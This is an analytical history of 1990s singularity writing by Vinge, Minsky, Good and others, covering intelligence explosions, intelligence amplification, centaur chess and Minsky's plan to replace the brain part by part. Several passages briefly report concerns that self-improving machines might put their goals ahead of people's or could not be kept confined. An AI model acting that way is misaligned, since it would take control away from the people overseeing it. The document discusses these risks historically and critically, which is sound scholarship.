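# Writing about the technological singularity in the 1990s: Vinge, Minsky, Hillis, Broderick, Bostrom, More and Vita-More

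## The idea before 1990 and the writers who took it up

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology creates an intelligence greater than human intelligence and the usual ways of forecasting human affairs stop working. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the phrase that meaning in the early 1980s. The idea, or ideas very close to it, reached a much wider public in the 1990s through Vinge, the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Daniel Hillis, the novelist and critic Damien Broderick, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, and the artist Natasha Vita-More.

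Writers on the singularity in the 1990s disagreed about when it would happen and whether to welcome it, and some expected improved people, not machines, to bring it about. The statistician I. J. Good had published most of the core argument by 1965, and the word "singularity" is older still.

### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and one of the founders of electronic computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann* (1958), his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how fast technology was advancing and changing the way people live. The trend seemed to point to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence account paraphrases the conversation, does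 not date it and does not mention thinking machines. Just before it, he reported von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, which suggests that the two men were talking about civilisation in general.

"Essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. The function 1/z has an ordinary singularity at zero: it grows without limit as z approaches zero, so one can at least say that it tends to infinity. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity there. In every neighbourhood of zero, its values come as close as one likes to every complex number, and it has no limit at zero, not even infinity. Ulam may not have meant anything so exact, but the technical sense suits the later idea better than the popular gloss that a singularity is where a function becomes infinite. Kevin Kelly put that gloss to Vinge in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for Wired magazine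 from about 1995, and Vinge answered that he used the word because nothing beyond the point can be known.

Ulam described von Neumann's forecasting in similar language. A deep knowledge of history let him predict by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical method of extending a function beyond its original domain. Von Neumann correctly predicted most of the events leading to the Second World War, but he wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after it.

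Von Neumann came closer to a theory of runaway machines in lectures he gave in 1949. He said that automata below a certain complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, but above it each can build something more complex, and the process "can become explosive" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Ulam's account does not connect this idea with the remark about a singularity, and crediting von Neumann with the modern idea is generous. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted the remark and added that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds.

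### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained why machines might take over quickly. The novelist Samuel Butler had already warned of a machine takeover in 1863, and Turing himself had done so in 1951.

Good wrote the idea down in 1959, and in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) he set it out almost as a construction plan. He believed the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could do that could probably build the equivalent of a human baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. One would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than ever before. His guess for the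 date was 1978. If machine intelligence turned out to have a limit, he thought specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

The version that people usually quote came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
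2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines still.
4. Those machines could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

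Most of Good's argument follows from his definition. A machine that outperforms every person at every mental task must outperform the engineers who built it, so it should be able to improve on their work, including its own design. An "explosion" also requires that improvements remain about as easy to make as before, which Good did not prove. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many redesigns would fit within four years. But if redesigns arrive at regular intervals and each yields half the gain of the last, the total gain will never reach twice the first. Good's five steps do not establish which case is closer to the truth, and much of the later disagreement over speed is about this question.

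The computer scientist B. V. Bowden objected that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought that for perhaps twice the cost one could build an ultraintelligent one. He saw the gap between an ordinary mind and a brilliant one as small compared with the distance engineers must cover to reach an ordinary one.

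He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. He also expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which fairly describes the strongest AI systems today. He found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction.

### Vinge and Minsky in the 1980s

The word and the mechanism came together in science fiction. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and had published stories since the 1960s. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He reasoned that once a human-equivalent intelligence existed, the creative push would no longer come from people, so they could not know where it would lead.

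Vinge put this into a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of Omni magazine. His own bibliography lists it as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The column compared the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", which moves the image from mathematics to physics. No signal escapes from a black hole, so an outside observer cannot see what happens inside. Vinge was speaking partly as a novelist with a professional problem. He wrote that an author setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

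The singularity that Ulam reported required only fast change, but Vinge wanted a particular cause, the arrival of something smarter than people. Without it, Vinge later wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Other people soon lost this distinction. In the magazine Analog in 1989, the writer Marc Stiegler described the singularity as a time when technology changes too quickly for anyone to keep up. By 1994 a contributor to Science Fiction Eye was joking about it as an illness whose victims called microelectronics a doomed industry.

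In *An Apocalypse of Self-Abdication*, a chapter of his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier recalls a version of the idea that Minsky used to tell over dinner in the early 1980s. In it, robots begin building slightly better copies of themselves twenty or thirty years into the twenty-first century. The second generation builds a third in less time, and so on, and people go on thinking they are in charge until one day they clearly are not. Minsky's story describes the same process as Good's explosion, but makes explicit that each generation takes less time to build than the one before.

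Lanier published the memory more than 25 years after the dinners, in an attack on the idea, which he likens to the evangelical belief in the Rapture, so he may have coloured some of it. But Minsky (1984), in an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, warned against giving programs the means to make themselves ever more powerful. He wrote that a slight accident of careless design would be enough for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. He did not mention ever-shorter generations, but he was worrying about self-improving machines in print within a few years of the dinners, which makes Lanier's memory easier to believe.

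### The vocabulary of the 1990s

Good had little to base his dates on. Writers in the 1990s thought Moore's law gave them a firmer basis. This is the observation that the computing power a given sum of money buys doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, later a cofounder of the chip maker Intel, had noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. In the 1990s, estimates of the doubling time for computing power ranged from 12 to 24 months. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies computing power by 32 and the faster rate by about a thousand.

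The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* (1988) compared the power of computers and brains, favored the fast end of that range. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected a thousandfold gain within the decade. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought such curves to the largest audience, though his book *The Singularity Is Near* did not appear until 2005.

Nanotechnology meant something more ambitious then than it does now. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, explained it as making materials and machinery by putting each atom and molecule precisely where one wants it. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued for it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he imagined molecular machines that could also copy themselves. People thinking about superhuman minds hoped it would produce very small, very fast computers, and perhaps tools fine enough to repair or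 replace parts of a brain.

Uploading means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind continues there. It would take a scan detailed enough to show how the nerve cells connect, a model of how each kind of cell behaves, and a computer large enough to simulate the whole brain. The economist Robin Hanson asked in 1994 what would happen to wages and population if uploads arrived before any other human-level artificial intelligence.

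Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed human biological limits. Its most organised believers in the 1990s were the Extropians, who had a magazine, an institute and, from 1991, an email list. Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in the list's debates. He began writing about the singularity as a teenager in 1996, and in 2000 he cofounded an institute to hasten it.

### Seven writers and their outlets

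Vinge (1944–2024) set out his case in a short paper, "The Coming Technological Singularity", where he predicted superhuman intelligence within about thirty years. He presented it in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. A slightly different version ran that winter in Whole Earth Review, a magazine with roots in the Californian counterculture.

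Minsky (1927–2016) cofounded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was one of the most famous people in the field. In "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", published in Scientific American in October 1994, he answered yes, because he thought people would gradually turn themselves into machines.

Hillis (born 1956) founded Thinking Machines, a company that built computers out of thousands of small processors working at once. His *Close to the Singularity* appeared in *The Third Culture* (1995), a book for general readers in which the literary agent John Brockman collected scientists' accounts of their own ideas. Hillis's book *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998) explains how computers work.

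Broderick (1944–2025) was an Australian science fiction writer with a doctorate in literary studies. In The Spike (1997), a trade book, he renamed the singularity after the shape of a steeply rising curve. The Last Mortal Generation (1999) is about the prospect of much longer lives.

Bostrom (born 1973), a Swedish philosopher, was a doctoral student in London when he published "How Long Before Superintelligence?" in the International Journal of Futures Studies in 1998. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field.

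More (born 1964), an English-born philosopher, co-founded the magazine Extropy in 1988, and the Extropian movement formed around it. His essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" (1990) gave the word "transhumanism" its modern meaning. Vita-More (born 1950), an American artist and designer in the same movement, treated the human body as something to redesign and wrote the Extropic Art Manifesto in 1997.

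| Year | Writer | Work | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | More | "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" | Extropy, the movement's magazine |
| 1993 | Vinge | "The Coming Technological Singularity" | NASA symposium, then Whole Earth Review |
| 1994 | Minsky | "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" | Scientific American |
| 1995 | Hillis | "Close to the Singularity" | Brockman's The Third Culture |
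| 1997 | Broderick | The Spike | Trade book |
| 1997 | Vita-More | Extropic Art Manifesto | The Extropian movement |
| 1998 | Bostrom | "How Long Before Superintelligence?" | International Journal of Futures Studies |
| 1998 | Hillis | The Pattern on the Stone | Trade book |
| 1999 | Broderick | The Last Mortal Generation | Trade book |

Few readers at the time would have grouped these seven writers together. They had different reputations to protect and said different things to different audiences, including engineers at the NASA meeting, subscribers to Scientific American and members of the Extropians' email list. Only Bostrom's paper appeared in an academic journal. More and Vita-More wrote largely for people who already agreed with them.

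The grouping of these writers is a product of hindsight, and anthologies have reinforced it. More and Vita-More reprinted Vinge's 1993 paper in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), a volume of what they called classical and contemporary essays. Minsky's 1994 essay now appears in most histories of the singularity, though it never uses the word. Some of the writers did have personal links. Brockman's note to Minsky's *Smart Machines* (1996) lists Minsky among the cofounders of Thinking Machines, and Vinge's 1993 paper drew on the debates at a workshop the company held in August 1992. In *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001), Broderick described Vinge explaining the singularity to a San Diego computing society in February 1995.

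The surviving record is also lopsided because members of the Extropians' list had agreed to keep their early discussions private. Many of the ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public first came up in those discussions. Muehlhauser judged it nearly impossible to get everyone's permission to publish them.

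## Vinge's argument: four routes and a runaway

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, mixed science, fiction and some personal unease, but the argument underneath is quite orderly:

1. Technology could produce an intelligence greater than human in several ways, most of which depend on better computers.
2. Computers have improved steadily for decades, so one of these ways will probably succeed soon, between 2005 and 2030.
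3. An intelligence greater than human would speed up progress, including progress in making still greater intelligences.
4. The resulting minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals, so people could neither forecast nor control what they did.
5. Each step along the way brings such a competitive advantage that no law or custom could stop it.

He concluded that the singularity will happen if it can, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards.

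Vinge found that people in conversation mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. Those who had thought longer about the subject complained most often about his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, as he remarked in his replies to the commentaries that Robin Hanson collected in 1998 from Bostrom, Broderick, More and others.

### The four routes

Vinge named four ways to get an intelligence greater than human:

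- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman intelligence.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so close that the user in effect becomes superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Every route except the biological one depends largely on better computer hardware. In his 2003 annotations to the paper, Vinge added that the biological route also depends on it indirectly, presumably because biologists need computers to make sense of their data.

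Vinge took confidence from there being several routes. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) still called this one of his strongest arguments, and he counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers working on one route or another, many without knowing it. The reasoning is sound if the routes can fail separately. Four independent projects with a 30 percent chance each would give a 76 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But Vinge's routes all depend on hardware, and all would suffer if it stopped improving. If their success depended entirely on hardware, having four routes would make success little more likely than having one.

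He also changed the list over time. In the 2010 version, "Digital Gaia" replaces the separate entry for improved biology. It is a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors, embedded in people and in everything they make, which might together form an intelligence without anyone building a central machine.

### Why progress would run away

Vinge argues for a runaway by analogy with evolution, based on how long it takes to test an idea. Animals mostly test a new way of living by living it. If it fails they die, and if it works their descendants slowly spread it. In Vinge's phrase, "the world acts as its own simulator". People can imagine an action, see how it would go wrong and drop it. An engineer can reject a dozen bad bridge designs in an afternoon without building any of them. This lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought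 a machine that ran such simulations much faster would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals.

The analogy explains why thinking speeds things up, but it is less useful for estimating by how much. Imagining can replace testing only where the imagined model is accurate. The engineer can calculate the load on a bridge because the physics is well understood, but a chemist with a new drug still has to give it to patients and wait, and a faster mind would have to wait just as long. A runaway would probably go furthest in mathematics and software, where most testing happens on paper or inside a computer, and move more slowly in medicine. In 1998 Vinge acknowledged that there might be obstacles nobody had guessed, though he suspected that some of the supposed barriers were misconceptions.

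Vinge's argument also requires more intelligent entities to keep creating still more intelligent ones. He wrote only that there "seems no reason why" faster progress would not include this, on a still shorter time scale. Good had made the same argument for an intelligence explosion, and neither of them showed that each improvement would be as easy as the last. Vinge called the result an exponential runaway and later insisted that he had never meant anything would become infinite. An exponential curve stays finite at every date, but his "still shorter time scale" sounds more like redesigns that each take half the time of the last. Infinitely many such redesigns would fit into a finite time, so something has to slow the process down eventually, and Vinge did not say what.

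For years, Vinge used the rise of humanity as his model. In a 2008 article, which Gizmodo quoted, he wrote that early humans could bring about change orders of magnitude faster than other animals. By 2010 he thought the Cambrian explosion, the appearance of many complex forms of life about half a billion years ago, might be a closer match. It took millions of years, and he thought the coming era might see as much variety in decades. He now expected many kinds of new mind at once, whereas the older comparison had suggested a single successor to humanity.

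### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a higher kind, which he admitted was hard to describe.

Speed alone would make a mind formidable. A mind that worked a million times faster than a person's would get through five years of thought in under three minutes, and about 19,000 years in a week. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He doubted that people could keep any superhuman mind confined.

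To show the limits of speed alone, Vinge asked his readers to imagine running a dog's mind very fast. Would a thousand years of a dog's life add up to any human insight? He conceded that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed fast minds of the human type, and that the strong kind of superintelligence was the better guide to what would follow.

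The dog example weakens Vinge's own analogy. People outdid the animals because they gained a new ability, trying things out in their heads. Machines, as he described them, would outdo people by doing the same thing faster, which is only weak superhumanity. If speed does so little for a dog, it is not obvious that speed would lift machines as far above people as people are above dogs. Vinge could reply that a dog cannot improve its own brain, while a fast mind of human quality could do a century of research into better minds in a morning. This is a good reply, but it means the runaway depends more on skill at that research than on speed of thought.

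Hanson argued, on different grounds, that a creature that has reached the human level can understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly, so people are not in the dog's position. Vinge had no decisive answer and said the more level-headed view had grown on him over the previous five or ten years. He sketched a being whose conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but which had extraordinarily good intuition because far more went on unconsciously than in a human brain. Such a being would have strongly superhuman abilities and still be fairly easy to imagine.

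### Intelligence amplification

Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier route to superhuman minds than AI, which was what people usually had in mind when they discussed them. Engineers who start with a person have only to add to a brain in which evolution has already solved the hardest problems, while AI researchers must first find out what a mind is and then build all of it. He pointed to conjectural precedents in biology, such as the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals. He also believed amplification was already under way, since it happens whenever people get better at finding and sharing information. Even in 1993, he wrote, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

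A computer science department of the time could have started several of his proposed projects right away. One was groupware, software for people working as a team. He wanted designers to regard the team as a "combination organism" and to write rules of order for it, so that members could contribute what they knew without their egos getting in the way. Another was to treat the internet as a joint tool of people and machines. He thought this was moving faster than anything else on the list and might bring on the singularity before anything else did. He suspected that the computer systems of the day would already have broken under their own complexity without the help that administrators gave one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

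His more distant projects involved wiring computers to nerves. A link of only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and one through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second. Adding a fast new channel to a fully developed brain seemed so difficult that he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the connection.

Vinge was right that the internet mattered, though it contributed to a different route, artificial intelligence. AI companies trained the language models of the 2020s largely on text that people had put online, so the people on the network helped to build an artificial mind separate from their own. Vinge had expected some overlap between the routes, writing that work on AI would often have uses in amplification and vice versa. He had also hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but he ended up unsure.

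Chess directly tested amplification. Vinge proposed that tournaments should admit teams made up of a person and a computer, and later discovered that Good had suggested the same idea in 1965. The former world champion Garry Kasparov took up the idea after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled hoping for "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". Between 2005 and 2008 an Abu Dhabi group sponsored eight "freestyle" tournaments, where players could use computers freely. The human-computer teams, nicknamed centaurs, beat both the best humans and the best machines playing alone, according to Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*.

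Their lead over the machines may have been small. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at Buffalo, used a 2013 chess program to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* reports that the teams took 42 of the top 50 places for matching the program's top-rated moves, but their average error was slightly larger than the machines'.

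The programs kept improving while their human partners did not. Chow (2010), in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, already expected future gains to come mainly "from the silicon side". Results in correspondence chess, where players have a long time to think and may use any program, support this prediction. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, described winning the 32nd world title with a score of plus two, helped by an opponent's clerical error. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reported that the next final had 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one player had died, and that ten people shared the title. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes how software now even decides which program to trust in a given position, which had often been the human's main contribution.

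*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes augmentation, where a person plays better with a machine's help, from synergy, where the team also beats the machine. Amplification needs synergy to reach superhumanity before AI does. In chess, synergy lasted perhaps a decade and came only after a machine had beaten the world champion. This is awkward for Vinge, even though chess is a harsh test because perfect play probably ends in a draw and strong programs leave a partner little to add.

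### Does competition make it unavoidable?

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings a great economic, military or even artistic advantage. Banning such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first.

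The reasoning has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two rivals would rather that neither built a superhuman mind than that both did. But each does better by building one, whatever the other does, so both go ahead. More rivals make the problem worse, because it takes only one to break an agreement to hold back.

This argument assumes that winning the race brings some advantage. Vinge thought the last step would bring none. He insisted that a machine of the sort Good described would be no more humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed this would have no reason to race for such a machine, whatever its rivals did. The argument still holds because the smaller steps before it do bring an advantage, and nobody can be sure which step is the last. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved, who would think they were "just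 tweaking some parameters". On that reading, the singularity is hard to avoid because governments are competing and don't know where the dangerous step lies. If they knew, they might manage to stop short of it.

A ban also has to be enforceable, and Vinge's own emphasis on hardware suggests that one could be. The largest AI systems of the 2020s need enormous data centres and chips that only a few companies can make, which are much easier to monitor than individual programmers. The historical evidence is inconclusive. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have refrained, but Vinge's argument requires only one to go ahead, and several did. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, but a country gains little by cloning people, so Vinge would not have predicted a race. Competition makes a permanent, worldwide halt very hard to maintain, but it does not make the singularity inevitable,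 and a delay of decades remains possible.

Vinge himself softened the claim. In the same paper, he compared the singularity to an avalanche whose start people can influence even if they cannot stop it. In 1998, he warned that many successful ideologies have paired "this is good" with "this is inevitable", and admitted that the combination appealed to him. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) called the singularity only the most likely non-catastrophic future.

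### How it might fail

Vinge took more trouble than most forecasters to say how he could be wrong. At a workshop in 1992, he had heard some participants conjecture that a single nerve cell does far more computing than was generally believed. If so, the computers of the day fell short of a brain by a factor of as much as ten billion, and hardware that doubled in power every 18 months would need about 50 years to close the gap. Vinge's argument could still hold, but his dates would be wrong. He thought it would be worse if engineers failed to automate the design of ever more complex hardware and progress levelled off in the early 2000s, as he feared it might. Progress continued, however, and in 2010 Vinge reported that computers had reached a petaflop, a thousand trillion operations a second, and were still keeping up with Moravec's projections.

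Vinge also mentioned the arguments of the mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against thinking machines. Searle held that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything. He may be right, but a runaway requires only machines that design better machines, whether or not they understand what they are doing. Vinge's talk of computers "waking up" made his argument seem more vulnerable to this objection than it was.

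By 2003 Vinge had settled on what he considered the strongest argument against his view, one he had left out of the original paper. People might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never learn to organise it. He put this half-seriously as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which held that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware's power would then add the same amount to that maximum. While Moore's law lasted, software would improve at a slow, steady pace, with no explosion. Vinge admitted that he had bungled the law by not saying how to measure effectiveness.

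In his 2007 talk he described what living in such a world would be like. Large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can hide the failures. Customers stop asking for faster computers because they cannot use the extra speed, and manufacturers slow down, so Moore's law ends without reaching a physical limit. Data storage is among the last things to stop improving. People have superb home entertainment and huge databases that nobody can use properly, and they call the period the Age of Failed Dreams. In 2040 old computer enthusiasts wander their retirement homes asking where the singularity is.

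Vinge connected this future with *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) by Gunther Stent, a molecular geneticist at Berkeley who had predicted the end of progress for different reasons. Stent thought progress comes from a drive to master the outside world, which parents pass on to their children when life is insecure. By making life secure, progress would slowly destroy that drive. He saw the beats and hippies as the first sign of this. He thought the arts were ending too, because artists had no rules left to break. He predicted that chemistry and biology would soon run out of deep problems, thought physics was becoming too expensive, and doubted that evolution had fitted the human brain for the mathematics to come. He expected a long, comfortable age of leisure.

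Two Caltech professors reviewed Stent's book side by side in 1970. The biologist Max Delbruck found it bold and important. The chemist Richard Dickerson countered that farming had also freed people from a constant struggle to eat. Some of them no doubt became idle, but the surplus supported craftsmen, cities and writing. Dickerson also found Stent inconsistent for arguing that chemistry and biology were at a dead end because their subject matter was finite, and that physics was at one because its subject matter was infinite.

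Stent wrote that his forecast would fail in one case, if something more intelligent than people appeared. This exception makes sense because he blamed part of the slowdown on the limits of the human brain. It is also why Vinge found him useful, and Vinge cites Stent's book in his remark about a glut of riches.

### The signs to watch for

Since he could picture both futures, Vinge told readers what signs to look for. Machines would take over higher and higher jobs, only a shrinking elite would do truly productive work, and lasting technological unemployment would finally arrive. Radical ideas would also become commonplace ever faster. He said that when he started writing, an idea took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 it seemed to take more like eighteen months. He added that his imagination might just be failing with age.

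In 1998 Vinge named a clue he found striking. If programmers went on specifying every step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to get results from powerful hardware by unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. This sign has come true most clearly. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming step by step, took over image recognition from 2012, within his period, and the strongest AI systems of 2026 are all neural networks. The same change reached chess, where Edwards saw neural networks replace brute-force search programs in about two years.

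Automation is also plainly reaching higher-level jobs. AI systems now write much of the software at the companies that build them, and programming was about the highest-level job in Vinge's own field. Ideas probably do travel faster, but nobody has a good measure of this.

Two of his signs concern the demand for people, and they are less clear. Vinge expected that on a true path to the singularity, the best research groups would not be short of scientists and engineers. In 2025 the leading AI companies were still bidding fiercely for human researchers, even as their models took on more of the work. The other sign was lasting unemployment. Some occupations have shrunk, but workers who lose a job to a machine can mostly still find another.

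## Minsky: replacing the brain part by part

Vinge thought that adding to a human brain would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing. Minsky took a similar idea further in his 1994 essay "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", which started from health and opened with Benjamin Franklin's rhyme about being healthy, wealthy and wise. He expected people to replace their worn-out organs, then attach extra parts to their brains, and finally swap the whole brain, piece by piece, for something better, by which point, he wrote, "we'll be making ourselves into machines".

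### Why medicine is not enough

Medicine had greatly lengthened the average life without moving the maximum. According to figures Minsky took from Roy Walford, a pathologist at UCLA, the average was about 22 years in ancient Rome, about 50 in developed countries in 1900 and about 75 in the 1990s, but in every period the oldest people died at around 115. That limit was slightly too low even when Minsky wrote, because Jeanne Calment of France was already 119. She died in 1997 at 122 and no one has broken her record, so the pattern has held up well.

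Minsky attributed the limit to evolution. Genes spread when their carriers leave many descendants, which usually depends more on breeding early than on living long. Once parents have raised their young, natural selection does little to keep them alive, and it may even work against them if they compete with their offspring. One species of octopus stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, but removing a certain gland makes it keep eating and live twice as long. Minsky guessed that people outlive other primates because human infants are so helpless that they benefited from having grandparents with survival tips.

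Even if every disease were cured, the body would still wear out. Each cell runs thousands of chemical processes that sometimes go wrong, in too many ways for any set of small repairs to fix. A computer can check its most important programs against spare copies, but a body has no comparable record of which cells belong where. Minsky thought evolution could not have produced one, because perfect error correction would stop mutation and the species could no longer adapt. This argument is weak because evolution needs mutations in eggs and sperm, and an animal could in principle repair its other cells without touching those. Some animals also age more slowly than he knew. He knew of no recorded animal that had reached 200, though he allowed that one might exist, and in 2016 biologists estimated that a Greenland shark had lived for at least 272 years.

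Genetic engineering might lengthen life somewhat. Minsky estimated that perhaps a hundred genes explain why people live almost twice as long as chimpanzees, but he saw no guarantee that changing another hundred would add another century. His evidence supports this caution better than it supports his unqualified claim that biology cannot bring about the future he wanted.

He also thought a longer life would be wasted on a brain that had filled up or stopped improving. Humanity seemed to him to have reached an intellectual plateau, and he asked whether Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes and whether any recent playwright had topped Shakespeare. But comparing a few geniuses reveals little about everyone else. In the 1980s James Flynn had shown that scores on intelligence tests had been rising for decades in many countries, although psychologists still argue about what the rise means.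 Minsky's complaint that brains are slow was stronger, because he could put a number on it.

### From extra parts to a new brain

Minsky described hearts as pumps and muscles as motors, and expected engineers to replace them all eventually. A brain transplant would defeat its purpose, because the patient would lose the knowledge and processes that make up their identity. But surgeons might replace worn areas with fetal cells grown in the laboratory. The new tissue would contain no knowledge, though this might not matter much if the brain stores each piece of knowledge in several places and can retrain the tissue.

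Minsky expected improvements to follow the repairs. A brain has hundreds of specialised regions, and he thought that as soon as researchers understood one, somebody would try to extend it. They might connect the new devices through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Later they could attach devices anywhere in the brain and eventually replace the original parts.

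To replace a whole brain, engineers would have to know how each synapse, the junction where a signal passes from one nerve cell to another, relates to the two cells it joins. They would also have to know how it responds to hormones, nutrients and other chemicals nearby. Minsky argued that a copy can leave out most details, because a brain that depended on every detail of its smallest parts would never have worked. Each biological system has evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens in the smaller systems beneath it, so a copied part only has to produce the same important effects on other parts.

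This is probably the strongest argument in the essay. People remain themselves through fevers, strong coffee and the steady loss of nerve cells. But the argument leaves open which details matter. In 1986, biologists published a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells. The map alone has never been enough to predict the worm's behavior, partly because it does not show how strong each connection is, or whether that connection excites or quiets the next cell.

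Moravec wrote in the same year as Minsky that imitating nervous systems was slow because examining a working brain is tedious. He expected faster progress from robots that gained the abilities of animals a few at a time. Like Minsky, though, he thought engineers could probably preserve a person while replacing every part of the body and brain.

### The arithmetic

Minsky backed his plan with a series of short calculations, which are easy to check.

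| Minsky's result | Working | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A person remembers about 3 billion bits in a lifetime | 2 bits a second × 43,200 seconds (12 hours) a day × 36,525 days = 3.2 billion | Memory experiments |
| Memorising Shakespeare takes at least four years | 130 million bits ÷ 86,400 bits a day = 1,505 days | The same experiments and a doubtful count of the text |
| Machines could assemble a brain in minutes | 1 trillion parts ÷ (1 million machines × 1,000 parts a second) = 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes | Hoped-for nanotechnology |
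| One assembler becomes a billion within a year | 30 weekly doublings = 1.07 billion | Hoped-for nanotechnology |
| Half a minute could feel like a year | 31.6 million seconds ÷ 1 million = 32 seconds | The speed of chips, extended to minds |

The memory rate came from Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research. In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated in several ways how much an adult retains, and the estimates clustered around a billion bits. Merkle (1988) explained the method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. Landauer reanalysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would count. To remove the effect of lucky guesses, he compared the participants' scores with those of people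 who had never seen the material. He then divided what remained by the time spent learning and got close to two bits a second for every kind of material.

The Shakespeare calculation is less reliable. At the usual eight bits a letter, 130 million bits is about 16 million letters, roughly three times the length of the complete works. English is also so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, which reduces the complete works to some five million bits. Learning them at Landauer's rate would take two months, which is surely faster than anyone could memorise the plays. Landauer measured his rate largely by testing whether people recognised things, so it is a poor guide to how quickly they can learn to recite them.

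The two rows on construction describe machines that nobody has built. Minsky chose the number of machines and their speed himself. He assumed a trillion components here, but elsewhere he put the number of synapses in the brain at about a hundred trillion. With that many parts, construction would take 28 hours instead of 17 minutes, though the delay would hardly matter if such machines existed. Chipmakers now put billions of components on a single chip, but they do it by patterning layers of material, the kind of method Minsky expected atom-by-atom assembly to replace.

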